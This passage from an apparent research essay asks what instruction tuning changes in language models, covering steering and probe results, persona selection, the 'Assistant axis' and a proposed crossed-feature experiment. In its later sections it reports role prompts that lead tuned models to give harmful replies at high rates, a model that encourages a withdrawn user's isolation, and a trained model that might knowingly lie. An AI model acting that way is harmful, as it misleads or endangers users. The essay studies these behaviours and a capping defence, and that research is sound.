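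The steering results are weaker than the table suggests. On a subset of 24 messages, steering towards evaluation instead of recognition changed the number of replies with feedback by 14 for Qwen2.5-3B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B. The strongest of 48 random directions of the same size changed it almost as much, by 13 and 15. The same steering also reduced feedback that senders had asked for, from 77% to 7% of replies for Qwen2.5-3B and from 80% to 12% for Qwen2.5-7B, which looks more like turning off feedback than respecting the sender's wishes.

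Kwon answers this objection by arguing that the steering direction is nearly perpendicular to the one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. But Kwon also describes the second direction as noisy, and two perpendicular directions can still have the same effect on a reply.

Only this contrast has fully controlled causal tests. Steering also worked on Qwen2.5-3B for the contrast between wanting to vent and wanting advice, but Kwon reports no comparison with random directions for it. For a third contrast, between wanting support and wanting help, the probe scored 71% to 86%, but random directions changed the replies about as much as the learned direction did.

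### What this implies about tuning

The newer results suggest that a base model already represents what the user wants, and that tuning changes whether the reply reflects it. The first claim has reasonable support, but the base checkpoints may have been trained on instruction data, so the results don't show that a model can learn this representation from ordinary text alone.

The second half is still a guess because Kwon scored replies only from tuned models. Tuning may have caused the failure. One sender who wanted recognition got the reply "I'm here to help you with any feedback or guidance you need", which is typical of an assistant. A base model continuing a hobby forum thread might have congratulated the person.

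A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information, either. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that identified what a request required of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, along three dimensions at once, for 94% of 920 requests before the model had written anything. The model could still ignore those requirements in its reply. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separates the question of whether information can be decoded from the question of whether the model uses it, for models instructed to deceive.

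Probes can also pick up wording in ways that Kwon's controls miss. The final words are identical, but activations at that position still carry information from the previous sentence. A word-counting program treats "blunt", "flaws" and "critique" as separate words, but a language model represents them as related, so the probe could be detecting talk of criticism. One check would be to attribute the wish to someone else, as in "My brother always wants people to be blunt about his work. I'm just proud of this one." If the probe still predicted "evaluation", it would be responding to the topic rather than the sender's intent.

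### Scoring matched messages on both versions

The missing comparison needs a base model and a copy of it with supervised tuning only. Both should receive the same messages as plain transcripts. Each pair of messages ends in the same words but has a different context, A or B, which sets the intent. The researcher also writes two replies of similar length and register. In the birdhouse example, R₁ congratulates the sender and R₂ offers criticism, while context A calls for R₁ and context B for R₂. The quantity to calculate is

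D = log [p(R₁ | A) / p(R₂ | A)] − log [p(R₁ | B) / p(R₂ | B)]

D measures how much a change in the user's intent shifts the model's preference between the replies. A general preference for one reply cancels out, so D avoids the problem with the yes-or-no scores.

Suppose the base model favours congratulation by 2 to 1 in context A and criticism by 2 to 1 in context B. D is then log 4, or about 1.4. If tuning multiplies the odds of criticism by ten in both contexts, the model favours criticism by 5 to 1 in A and by 20 to 1 in B. Like the three models in Kwon's study, it now criticises people who wanted recognition, but D is still log 4.

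Under the style account, tuning multiplies the probability of each reply by a score s(y) that doesn't depend on the message, so the scores always cancel and D stays the same. If D changes reliably across many pairs, tuning has done more than make certain kinds of reply more common.

Combined with a probe of the base model, D distinguishes three cases:

| Probe of base model | D before and after tuning | Interpretation |
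|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Clearly positive, then about the same | The base model's predictions already used the intent; tuning changed only general preferences |
| Succeeds | Near zero, then positive | Tuning connected an existing representation to the reply |
| Fails | Near zero, then positive | Tuning may have created the representation, or the probe missed it |

The researcher should also record how often each model ranks the right reply first, since that is what users notice. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the payoff a model earned with the payoff it could have earned by acting on the beliefs that a probe extracted. A similar comparison for intent would need no steering. A simple program could choose R₁ or R₂ based on the probe's output on new wordings. If the program chose correctly for 95% of messages and the model ranked the right reply first for only 60%,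 the model would not be using much of the information in its activations. Making this comparison before and after tuning would show whether tuning narrows the gap.

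## Testing whether tuning gives the model a speaker with a purpose

A model may represent what a user wants and still reply in the voice of someone who won't provide it. The purpose account holds that a base model can write as anyone, and that tuning makes one helpful speaker the default. *llms roleplay characters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives examples of how a few words can suggest a writer. A lower-case remark that a Tolkien film "is the vibes movie" suggests a casual Tumblr user, while a notice moving a board meeting because the finance chief has a scheduling conflict suggests an executive's assistant. But a tuned model writes as a helper even when the prompt describes nobody, and the purpose account has to explain why.

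### Choosing among speakers

Marks and colleagues describe the process as Bayesian updating. Pretraining leaves the model with a probability for each character that the Assistant might turn out to be, including rude and manipulative ones. Every training pair then counts as evidence. It raises the weight of characters who would give that response to that request and lowers the weight of the rest. With c for a character, the idea can be written as

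p_tuned(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) · p(c | x, training pairs)

This is Andreas's sum over possible authors, with the training pairs added to the evidence about who is writing. The table works through an example with invented numbers, in which the request is for tiramisu and the training response is a full recipe:

| Speaker | Before tuning | Chance of writing such a recipe | After one pair | After two pairs |
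|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds another request | 90% | 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Makes a joke of it | 8% | 5% | 28% | 4% |
| Helps | 2% | 50% | 71% | 96% |

On the style account, tuning also reweights replies, but according to how they look. A change of speaker should have wider effects, because a speaker has beliefs and habits that the training pairs never mention. Marks and colleagues cite a model trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century, and claimed that the United States has 38 states. The style account has trouble explaining that claim, because an answer of 38 looks much like an answer of 50.

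In another experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German. Imitation of the training responses can't explain this, because no training example showed the model doing so. Both experiments show that a model can infer or learn facts about a speaker and then write accordingly. But those facts concerned a historical period and a language, so neither experiment shows that ordinary instruction data gives the speaker a purpose.

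Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is one consistent character, that the model always stays in character or plays the part well, or that the character explains everything the model does. They also allow for abilities learned after pretraining, since no character in the pretraining text knew Anthropic's format for calling software tools. These caveats are sensible, but they make the general theory hard to refute, because any lapse can be attributed to a different character or a poor performance. The theory's predictions about how a model will generalise from particular training data are easier to test.

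### A character with gaps

The table assumes that the speakers would respond differently. But someone who cares about the user's dinner and someone who only wants a good review might write the same recipes. Tuning on any number of those recipes would then leave the odds between the two speakers where pretraining set them.

This is a serious problem if a model learns little about the assistant character from pretraining, as nostalgebraist argues in *the void*. On this view, later writing about language models filled some of the gaps, so each generation of models can learn what an assistant is like partly from text about earlier ones.

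Several replies to nostalgebraist's essay dispute how much this matters. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but doubted that public discussion of misbehaving AI has much effect on later models. In a made-up example with one good and one bad character, he guessed that such text might shift the odds between them by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four. Later training applies vastly more pressure, but it can favour the good character only where the two would respond differently during training.

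Chris Leong pointed out that developers now write detailed specifications of how their assistants should behave, which leaves fewer gaps. Richard Ngo thought that people are similar, since they too start from vague ideas of who they are and work out the details later. Vivek Hebbar worried that training might not resemble Bayesian updating at all. If he is right, the table above and the formal version of persona selection are poor guides to what training does.

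### How to find the Assistant's direction

The best evidence that base models had already learned the role of a human helper comes from the Assistant direction mentioned earlier. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues extracted this direction from the tuned models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis* (2026).

They started with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and wrote five system prompts for each with the help of a language model. Under every prompt, the tuned model answered the same 240 questions, which gave 1,200 answers per role. One question asked how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. A second model filtered out answers that didn't take on the role. The researchers then averaged the activations over the remaining answers to each role, did the same for answers the model gave as itself, and calculated

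axis = (average activations as the Assistant) − (average over the roles the model fully played)

The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without treating the Assistant as special. It was similar to the axis, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer in all three models (identical directions have a similarity of 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Bards and ghosts were at one end, consultants and reviewers were at the other, and the default Assistant was close to the consultants' end.

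### "My job is to"

Lu and colleagues tested what this direction represents in a model before tuning. They steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along axes taken from the tuned versions. Base models don't reliably answer questions about themselves, so the researchers gave them the opening "My job is to" and collected 400 continuations at each steering strength. Another language model summarised and sorted the results.

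As the steering towards the Assistant got stronger, more continuations described supportive or professional work, such as a therapist's or a consultant's, and fewer described a spiritual or religious purpose. After the opening "I would describe myself as", the models increasingly chose words such as "friendly", "kind" and "helpful". Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant is mainly built from helpful, harmless human types that the base model already represents, and that associations such as being an AI come later. This would explain why a Claude model running a vending-machine business, in a case described by Marks and colleagues, told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

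The prompt "My job is to" tests for purpose more directly than anything in the register studies. But the axis contains every difference between an assistant's answers and the average answer of a bard, a ghost or a jester, including register. When the researchers steered tuned Llama and Gemma models far from the Assistant, the models wrote mystical, poetic prose. A direction that represented only sober prose could also produce more consultants and fewer prophets, because consultants tend to write soberly.

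A researcher could separate purpose from register by having one helpful speaker give the same advice in plain and in theatrical prose. The difference between the average activations for the two versions would give a direction for register. The researcher would then remove that direction from the axis and steer the base model with what remained. If the continuations still turned to helping people, the axis would contain something about purpose that register doesn't explain.

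It also matters that the base models were given these directions. Lu and colleagues had the base version of Gemma process the tuned version's role-played answers, and the main differences between roles were nearly the same as in the tuned model. The base model could therefore distinguish these speakers in text it was given. This doesn't show which speaker it would produce in its own text, which is what the purpose account says tuning changes.

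### Separating the weights from the chat template

Tuning could change the choice through the model's weights (its parameters), or it could teach the model to write as the Assistant only after the chat template's markers. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) tried to separate these effects in eight pairs of base and tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families.

Ten of the prompts invited the model to talk about itself, and each model answered every prompt ten times in each condition. A language model judged whether an answer contained a disclaimer, such as "I'm just a language model", and whether it claimed felt experience, with phrases such as "I feel". On 87 answers that Maczan labelled by hand, the two agreed perfectly about disclaimers. The average rates were:

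| | Base model, plain text | Tuned model, plain text | Tuned model, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of felt experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

Disclaimers rose by 41 percentage points, of which 24 came with the tuned weights in plain text and 17 with the template. The tuned weights also raised claims of felt experience by 9.5 points, but the template then lowered them by 14. Average self-reference, scored from 0 to 2, rose from 0.72 in base models to 1.27 in tuned models in plain text and 1.90 with the template. Tuning thus seems to make the speaker talk about itself more, while the template strongly affects what it claims to be.

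The split is provisional because Maczan did not test base models with the chat template, so we can't measure the effect of adding the template before the tuned weights. If a base model with the template had a disclaimer rate of 29%, the template would add 17 points in either order and the split would hold. If the rate stayed at 12%, the template would add nothing by itself, and the whole increase would depend on the tuned weights. A base model given the template might also produce gibberish, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found for a Qwen base model. Giving both the base and tuned models a plain transcript with the labels "User" and "Assistant" would be a useful substitute.

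Maczan also steered three of the tuned models along a direction for disclaimers. The headline result is for Llama 3.1 8B alone, where adding the direction raised the disclaimer rate from 52% to 70% and subtracting it lowered the rate to 25%. Across the three models, the rate averaged 56% without steering, 77% with the direction added and 40% with it subtracted.

The three models had disclaimer rates of 40%, 52% and 75% with the template and no steering, and 50%, 53% and 75% when Maczan removed the template and added the direction instead. For Llama and Gemma, the direction reproduced the template's effect on disclaimers almost exactly, and a random direction of the same size had little effect. For Qwen, the random direction lowered the rate by 25 points, more than the 10 points from subtracting the real direction. Maczan has no confirmed explanation for this, and it makes the Qwen result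 hard to interpret.

The study has a single author, covers no model above nine billion parameters and doesn't separate supervised tuning from preference training. A bigger limitation for the purpose account is that a disclaimer shows how the speaker talks rather than what it is trying to do, since a model can call itself a language model and then help, refuse or mislead the user. The comparison would be more informative about purpose if the judge recorded whether each reply helped.

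### Purpose or an imitation of it

Some philosophers would object that even helpful replies only imitate purpose. A speaker with a communicative intention, in the usual sense, wants to achieve something by having the listener understand them. Millière and Buckner (2024) allow that language models may have limited communicative intentions, while Rosen and Dale (2024) deny that models perform speech acts at all.

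In one of Lu and colleagues' test conversations, a simulated user was withdrawing from other people, and Qwen 3 32B replied "I will be with you forever". The sentence has the form of a promise, but a sceptic can reasonably say that no promise was made, because the model had no way of keeping it and nothing committed it to trying. The case for limited intentions is stronger with ordinary requests, where the reply depends on what the user asked for and tends to bring it about. For example, someone who asks how to reset a router and gets working instructions has received help, whatever one thinks about the model's state of mind.

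Marks and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by distinguishing the model from the character. They think it makes sense to attribute goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel, but find it less clear that this makes sense for the model that produces the character. They describe views of the model ranging from an operating system that runs a simulation and has no goals of its own to an alien actor that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. They don't know which view is right.

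The same reply can also come from different characters. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could write as Alice, who knows what happened and lies, or switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who is telling the truth. Only Alice intends to deceive. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to find out what else the speaker says and does.

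Researchers can test what tuning changes without settling whether the purpose is real. They can use a character's purpose to predict how the character will behave in new situations, as readers can with a fictional detective, and check those predictions on base and tuned models.

### Signs of a stable purpose

If tuning taught only a voice, the help should depend on that voice. If it taught a stable purpose, the help should continue when the format or the style changes and as the conversation goes on:

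| Change | If tuning taught only a voice | If tuning taught a stable purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No chat template | Help disappears along with the assistant's phrasing | Help continues as long as someone is clearly asking for it |
| A different style or role | Help falls as replies sound less like an assistant's | The tone changes, but the replies help as much |
| A long conversation | The tone may last while the help fades | The speaker still helps when the subject becomes difficult |

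Without the template, the model can stop responding as the default helper at all. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" as plain text. It produced the rest of a file from Jupyter, a program for writing documents that contain code, instead of a poem. A base model might well have done the same. A plain transcript would be a fairer test, because nothing in a bare line indicates that anyone is there to answer it.

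Other traits do appear outside the Assistant's turn. Marks and colleagues wrote a user's message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result, so the model had to finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, which varied the tasks and swapped the sides of the coin, the tuned model systematically favoured the result that led to its preferred task. The base model typically gave each side about 50%.

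An assistant's register can't explain this result, because the model was completing someone else's message and the choice came down to one word. Of the evidence here, this most clearly suggests that training after pretraining changes more than how a model sounds. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or that the model may have acquired preferences of its own. But preferring harmless tasks isn't the same as having the purpose of helping the user, and Sonnet 4.5's training had included much more than instruction tuning.

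A tuned model that rarely gives harmful replies can give them often when a prompt assigns it a different role. Lu and colleagues prompted three tuned models to play characters likely to comply with harmful requests. In these roles, the models gave harmful replies 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kinds of questions without a role.

The researchers then tried to keep the models near the Assistant's end of the axis with a method they call activation capping:

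h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is a layer's activations, v is the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If v has length 1 and τ is 5, an activation at position 3 moves up to 5, while one at position 7 stays there. The best settings for Qwen and Llama cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering performance on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

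In one conversation, Qwen was prompted to play a broker of inside information on companies. With capping, it still accepted the role but suggested ethical alternatives or refused. It thus played the broker without adopting the broker's aims, and a test needs this separation between voice and purpose. But this is only one conversation, and a researcher would have to find the same pattern across many roles.

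Lu and colleagues tested longer conversations by having other language models play the users, running 100 conversations of up to 15 turns in each of four areas. The tuned models stayed near the Assistant's end of the axis when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's next position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The speaker therefore seems to depend heavily on what the user has just written.

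A model can drift along the axis without losing its purpose. The researchers found that the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, yet the model gave more harmful replies as the demon. Across all roles, a model's position on the axis in the first turn correlated only moderately with harmful replies in the second, with an absolute value between 0.39 and 0.52.

The conversation with the withdrawn user is more revealing because Qwen's replies stayed warm and supportive in tone but didn't help the user. As the user cut off other people, the replies encouraged the isolation and missed a possible reference to suicide. Scoring only friendliness would not have detected this failure. With capping, the replies still offered comfort and also suggested contact with others.

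These conversations show how fragile a tuned speaker can be, but not how much of its purpose came from instruction tuning. To measure that, a researcher would run them on a base model and on a copy with supervised tuning only, using plain transcripts for both. The researcher should score each reply on whether it did what the user needed, giving warm and curt versions of the same reply equal scores. If tuning raised the score about as much late in the conversation as at the beginning, and did so both in a borrowed role and in the Assistant's own voice, that would be good evidence for a stable purpose.

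## Combining the tests in one experiment

The published results don't support ranking the accounts by how much of the gap each intervention closes, because researchers ran the interventions one at a time and their effects overlap. To find out how much each feature of the training data contributes, a researcher has to vary several features in the same experiment.

### Why the recovered shares cannot be ranked

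Hewitt and colleagues tried several interventions on Llama-2-7B, whose base version won 2.4% of comparisons. The table gives two recovered shares for each, one calculated in percentage points and one on a different scale, explained below:

| Intervention | Win rate | Share, percentage points | Share, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response tuning | 43.3% | 86% | 93% |
| Three-rule adapter | 24.4% | 46% | 69% |
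| GSM tuning | 23.7% | 45% | 68% |
| Poetry tuning | 22.9% | 43% | 67% |

In percentage points, the first three shares already add up to 177% of the gap, so the interventions must repair some of the same faults. For example, a response-tuned model has learned to stop at the end of its answer, and one of the adapter's rules also makes the base model stop. Adding that rule to the response-tuned model would probably improve it little.

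The shares also depend on the scale. For poetry tuning, the calculation in percentage points is

(22.9 − 2.4) / (50 − 2.4) = 20.5 / 47.6 = 43%

The log-odds of a win rate p are log(p / (1 − p)), which gives −3.71 for the base model, −1.21 for the poetry model and 0 for a win rate of 50%. The share is then

(−1.21 + 3.71) / (0 + 3.71) = 2.50 / 3.71 = 67%

On the log-odds scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large as a rise from 33% to 50%, because both roughly double the odds of winning. Percentage points show how many more comparisons a model wins, while log-odds suit a change that multiplies probabilities, as in the style account's formula, so neither scale is the single correct one.

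Two features can seem to reinforce each other on one scale but not on another. Suppose a model scores 5% with neither feature, 10% with either one alone and 17% with both. Together, the features add 12 percentage points, more than the 5 + 5 they add separately. In log-odds, they add 1.36 together, less than 0.75 + 0.75.

The formula doesn't work when tuning lowers the score. In the GSM8K results that An and colleagues report for Alpaca's data, the untuned Llama 3.1 8B scored highest and the response-tuned version lowest, yet the formula gives response tuning a recovered share of almost 260%.

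### Crossing three features of the training data

A joint experiment could start from one set of requests with good answers and make versions that differ in three features:

| Feature | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the request | "Write a recipe for tiramisu." | "I would like a recipe for tiramisu." |
| Register of the response | Full sentences, headings and numbered steps | The same quantities and steps in a quick note, as if from a friend |
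| Fit between the two | The tiramisu recipe | The answer to another request, chosen by shuffling |

Combining these gives eight training sets. Each is used to train five copies of the same base model, saved before its developers mixed in instruction data. That makes 40 training runs, which is practical with about a thousand examples per set.

The sets need the same number of examples, the same facts and responses of the same length. If the friendly notes were half as long, the models trained on them would probably write shorter answers, and length alone might determine their scores. Neither register should include offers of further help, because those would reveal the speaker's purpose.

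The same language model should write both registers, because who writes the training text can affect the results. In *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, Xie, Syu and Lee (2024) cut web articles in two and trained models to produce the second half from the first. Mistral 7B's score on MT-Bench, a conversation test that GPT-4 marks from 1 to 10, fell slightly from 3.73 to 3.57 with the original, human-written second halves, but rose to 7.29 when GPT-4 Turbo wrote them. Less than 1% of GPT-4 Turbo's continuations looked like instruction data, and in a smaller run, filtering out instructions and conversations hardly changed the score.

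This is further evidence against the command-language account, because the model improved without requests in its training data. It also means that comparing human-written notes with model-written assistant replies would mix the effect of register with the effect of who wrote the text.

Rewriting can also make answers less accurate. When Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite programming answers, the correctness rating stayed at 3.70, but rewrites by Llama 2 13B scored only 2.68. The researchers also discarded examples where rewriting had changed how predictable the answer was, which removed more than half of the LIMA set. In a joint experiment, a request that fails such a check should be removed from all eight sets so that they still cover the same subjects.

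Shuffling needs its own control. Shuffled pairs train the model to ignore the request, so if the shuffled models do badly, training may have destroyed a link between request and response that the base model already had. Response tuning, which trains on responses without requests, leaves that link alone. Adding two response-only training sets, one in each register, would therefore help show where the link comes from. If the models trained on responses alone do as well as those trained on fitting pairs, pretraining supplied the link. If they do as badly as the shuffled models, the fitting pairs probably taught it.

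### The closest published experiments

No published experiment seems to cross all three features. An and colleagues come closest. Their training sets either keep or remove the requests, and use either the original responses or versions refined for clarity, structure and tone. But removing a request removes both its content and its grammar, and the refined responses may be better as well as different in register. The design also has no shuffled pairs.

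Kung and Peng varied the task definitions and the worked examples in separate experiments, so their results can't show how the two combine. Their test of wrong answers also differs from shuffling responses, because the wrong answers appeared only in the prompt's examples and the model was still trained on correct outputs.

Xie and colleagues compared their continuations with ordinary instruction data. Mistral 7B scored 6.56 after training on 52,000 Alpaca requests with answers by GPT-4, and 6.75 after training on 10,000 continuations by GPT-4 Turbo. The two sets differ in subject, size and writer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of including requests in the training data.

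### Testing every model on every wording

Each model should receive the test requests as commands, questions and statements. If models trained on commands or on statements each do better on the wording they were trained on, they have become used to that wording. A test that used only commands would make this look like evidence that tuning teaches command language.

*When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* (2026) uses this kind of design for a single task, judging whether a text is relevant. It trains models with different wordings of the instruction and tests them on ten other wordings. The paper doesn't attribute the effects to any one property of the training wordings, because they differ in several properties at once.

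That caution applies to grammatical mood too. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) reports how well nine models followed instructions that set an exact count. A longer positive wording lowered compliance by 6.7 percentage points, and a positive wording that named the target later lowered it by 18.2 points. Statements are often longer than commands and name the thing wanted later, so they could do worse for either of those reasons rather than because of their mood. Testing several wordings in each mood, matched for length and word order, would reduce this risk.

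### One score for each account

For command language, the score could be the share of checkable constraints that a reply meets, as in IFEval, with each constraint given once as a command and once as a statement. The constraints should be unrelated to the assistant's usual style, such as including a certain word or answering in Italian, because a request for numbered points would favour models trained on numbered replies. The conflicting instructions that Farajidizaji and Raina used would be a good addition, because a polished style can't make up for failing to follow them.

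The style score is the distance between the grammatical features of a model's replies and those of an ordinary tuned model's. A classifier that recognises an answering tone is a poor substitute. The one in *Becoming self-instruct* classified 68% of GPT-2's outputs as answers, but only 62% of those from the instruction-tuned text-davinci-003.

To test whether a model recognizes the user's intent, the experiment can use requests that the user implies but doesn't state. For example, a user could write "My landlord only reads Spanish, and this has to reach him today" above a letter in English. A program can check whether the reply is in Spanish, and a person can check that it translates the letter. The experiment should also include a version of the prompt in which the landlord reads only English, so that a model can't score well by translating everything.

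The score for the speaker's purpose is how often a model still helps when a plain transcript replaces the chat template. The researcher should report this next to the rate with the template, since a model that rarely helps in either format hasn't kept a helpful role. Counting how often the model talks about itself wouldn't measure this. When Maczan asked factual questions, such as how a combustion engine works, base and tuned models all scored close to zero for self-reference, with or without the template.

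### Why a judged win rate is not enough

A single win rate would favour the style account, although it would be simpler. The judge sees the register in every reply, but only some requests contain a constraint or leave a wish unstated. The opponent is usually a tuned model that writes in the assistant's register, so replies in another register look worse from the start.

Xie and colleagues give a striking example. They trained Llama 3 8B on 300,000 continuations by GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, and compared it with Meta's own tuned version:

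| Version of Llama 3 8B | Judged win rate against GPT-4 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on continuations | 33.3% | 36.0% |
| Meta's Instruct model | 20.6% | 76.1% |

The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred the model that met fewer than half as many constraints as the other. Xie and colleagues warn that GPT-4 may favour models trained on its own text, and that their gains may come partly from imitating its style. They also got large gains with continuations by Anthropic's Claude 3 models, so GPT-4's preference for its own text probably doesn't explain all of the gains. But Claude also writes like an assistant, so the judge may still have rewarded that register.

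Hewitt and colleagues also used the win rate before the comparison, to choose how long to train each model. This selects the version of each model that best fits the judge's preferences. A joint experiment should train every model for the same number of steps or choose the number by some other measure.

Accuracy can also depend on style. Kung and Peng found that T0 scored 34.0% on classification tasks, while another model scored 44.3%. When they restricted both models to the permitted answers, T0 rose to 51.3% and the other model to 47.1%. T0 had been losing points for answers in the wrong form, so a program that checks answers should accept any reasonable layout.

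### An example with two features

Leaving out the wording of the request, suppose the four remaining kinds of model get these invented scores:

| | Note from a friend | Assistant's register |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled responses | 5 | 40 |
| Responses that serve the request | 30 | 50 |

Here, "purpose" stands for responses that serve the request. The contribution of each feature depends on which one comes first:

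| Order | Register adds | Purpose adds |
|---|---|---|
| Register first | 40 − 5 = 35 | 50 − 40 = 10 |
| Purpose first | 50 − 30 = 20 | 30 − 5 = 25 |
| Average | 27.5 | 17.5 |

The averages add up to 45, the whole difference between 5 and 50, which the recovered shares of separate interventions don't do. Economists call this average the Shapley value. With three features there are six possible orders, and the average effect of feature A is

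⅓ [v(A) − v(none)] + ⅙ [v(A, B) − v(B)] + ⅙ [v(A, C) − v(C)] + ⅓ [v(A, B, C) − v(B, C)]

where v is the score of the model trained with the listed features.

With only two features, the difference between the averages always equals the difference between the scores of the two models that have one feature each, here 40 − 30 = 10. The model with both features doesn't affect the ranking, so a report should give all four scores alongside the averages.

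The experiment should also score the untuned base model. The model with neither feature has still learned to use the chat template and end its replies, so its score of 5 may already include a gain from training.

If the effects added up, the model with both features would score 5 + 35 + 25 = 65. The shortfall of 15 could mean that the effects of register and purpose overlap, but it could also come from how the scores are measured. If they are win rates against a baseline trained on the same data as the model with both features, that model has to score about 50, however the features combine.

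*Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026) shows an extreme case of this. It tests an instruction in every combination of three positions in a prompt, including none. Compliance on one word-based measure was 73.4% with one copy and 74.8% with two, and the paper concludes that the benefit levels off after the first copy. But its additivity test counts the prompt without an instruction as zero, so additive effects would have required an impossible score of about 147% with two copies. The small gain from the second copy is still informative.

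Random variation between runs affects some of these numbers more than others. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, five runs per model give a standard error of about 3 points for the difference between two models and about 4.5 points for the shortfall of 15, which combines four models.

### What each result would mean

Each kind of training data will probably improve the score closest to it. A model trained on friendly notes will write like a friend, and this says little about what tuning normally teaches. The more telling results are those where a feature changes a score that it doesn't directly train:

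| Account | Pattern that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Command language | Models trained on statements mostly fail to follow commands, even when their training responses fit the requests |
| Response style | The assistant's register raises all four scores, while helpful notes from a friend add little |
| User's intent | Fitting pairs improve replies to implied requests in both registers, by more than training on responses alone |
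| Speaker's purpose | Models trained on helpful responses in either register keep helping without the template, even if they trained on responses alone |

The experiment doesn't test whether tuning adds new ability, because every training set contains the same facts and solutions.

Some results wouldn't let us separate the accounts. Suppose the scores were 5 with neither feature, 8 with register alone, 7 with purpose alone and 50 with both. Register would add 3 points without purpose and 43 with it, an average of 23. Purpose would add 2 points without register and 42 with it, an average of 22. Since each feature would do little without the other, we could conclude only that the model needs both, even though the similar averages make them look like two equal causes.

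Register and purpose may also be impossible to vary independently. To check this before training the model, people could read the responses without the requests and say what each writer seemed to want. If they thought the writers of the notes cared less about helping than the assistant did, the notes would differ from the assistant's replies in purpose as well as register. A large apparent effect of register could then be due to purpose, and more runs would not resolve the ambiguity.

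A clear pattern could still depend on the base model. A model pretrained on little informal conversation might learn badly from the notes, which would make the assistant's register look essential. Repeating the experiment on a second base model, pretrained on different text, would help detect this.

With four scores, two scales and ten training sets, a researcher could probably find some comparison to support any of the accounts. Researchers should therefore finalize the wordings, scores and decision rules before anyone looks at the results, as *When Does Supervised Fine-Tuning Reduce Instruction Sensitivity?* did with its instruction sets.
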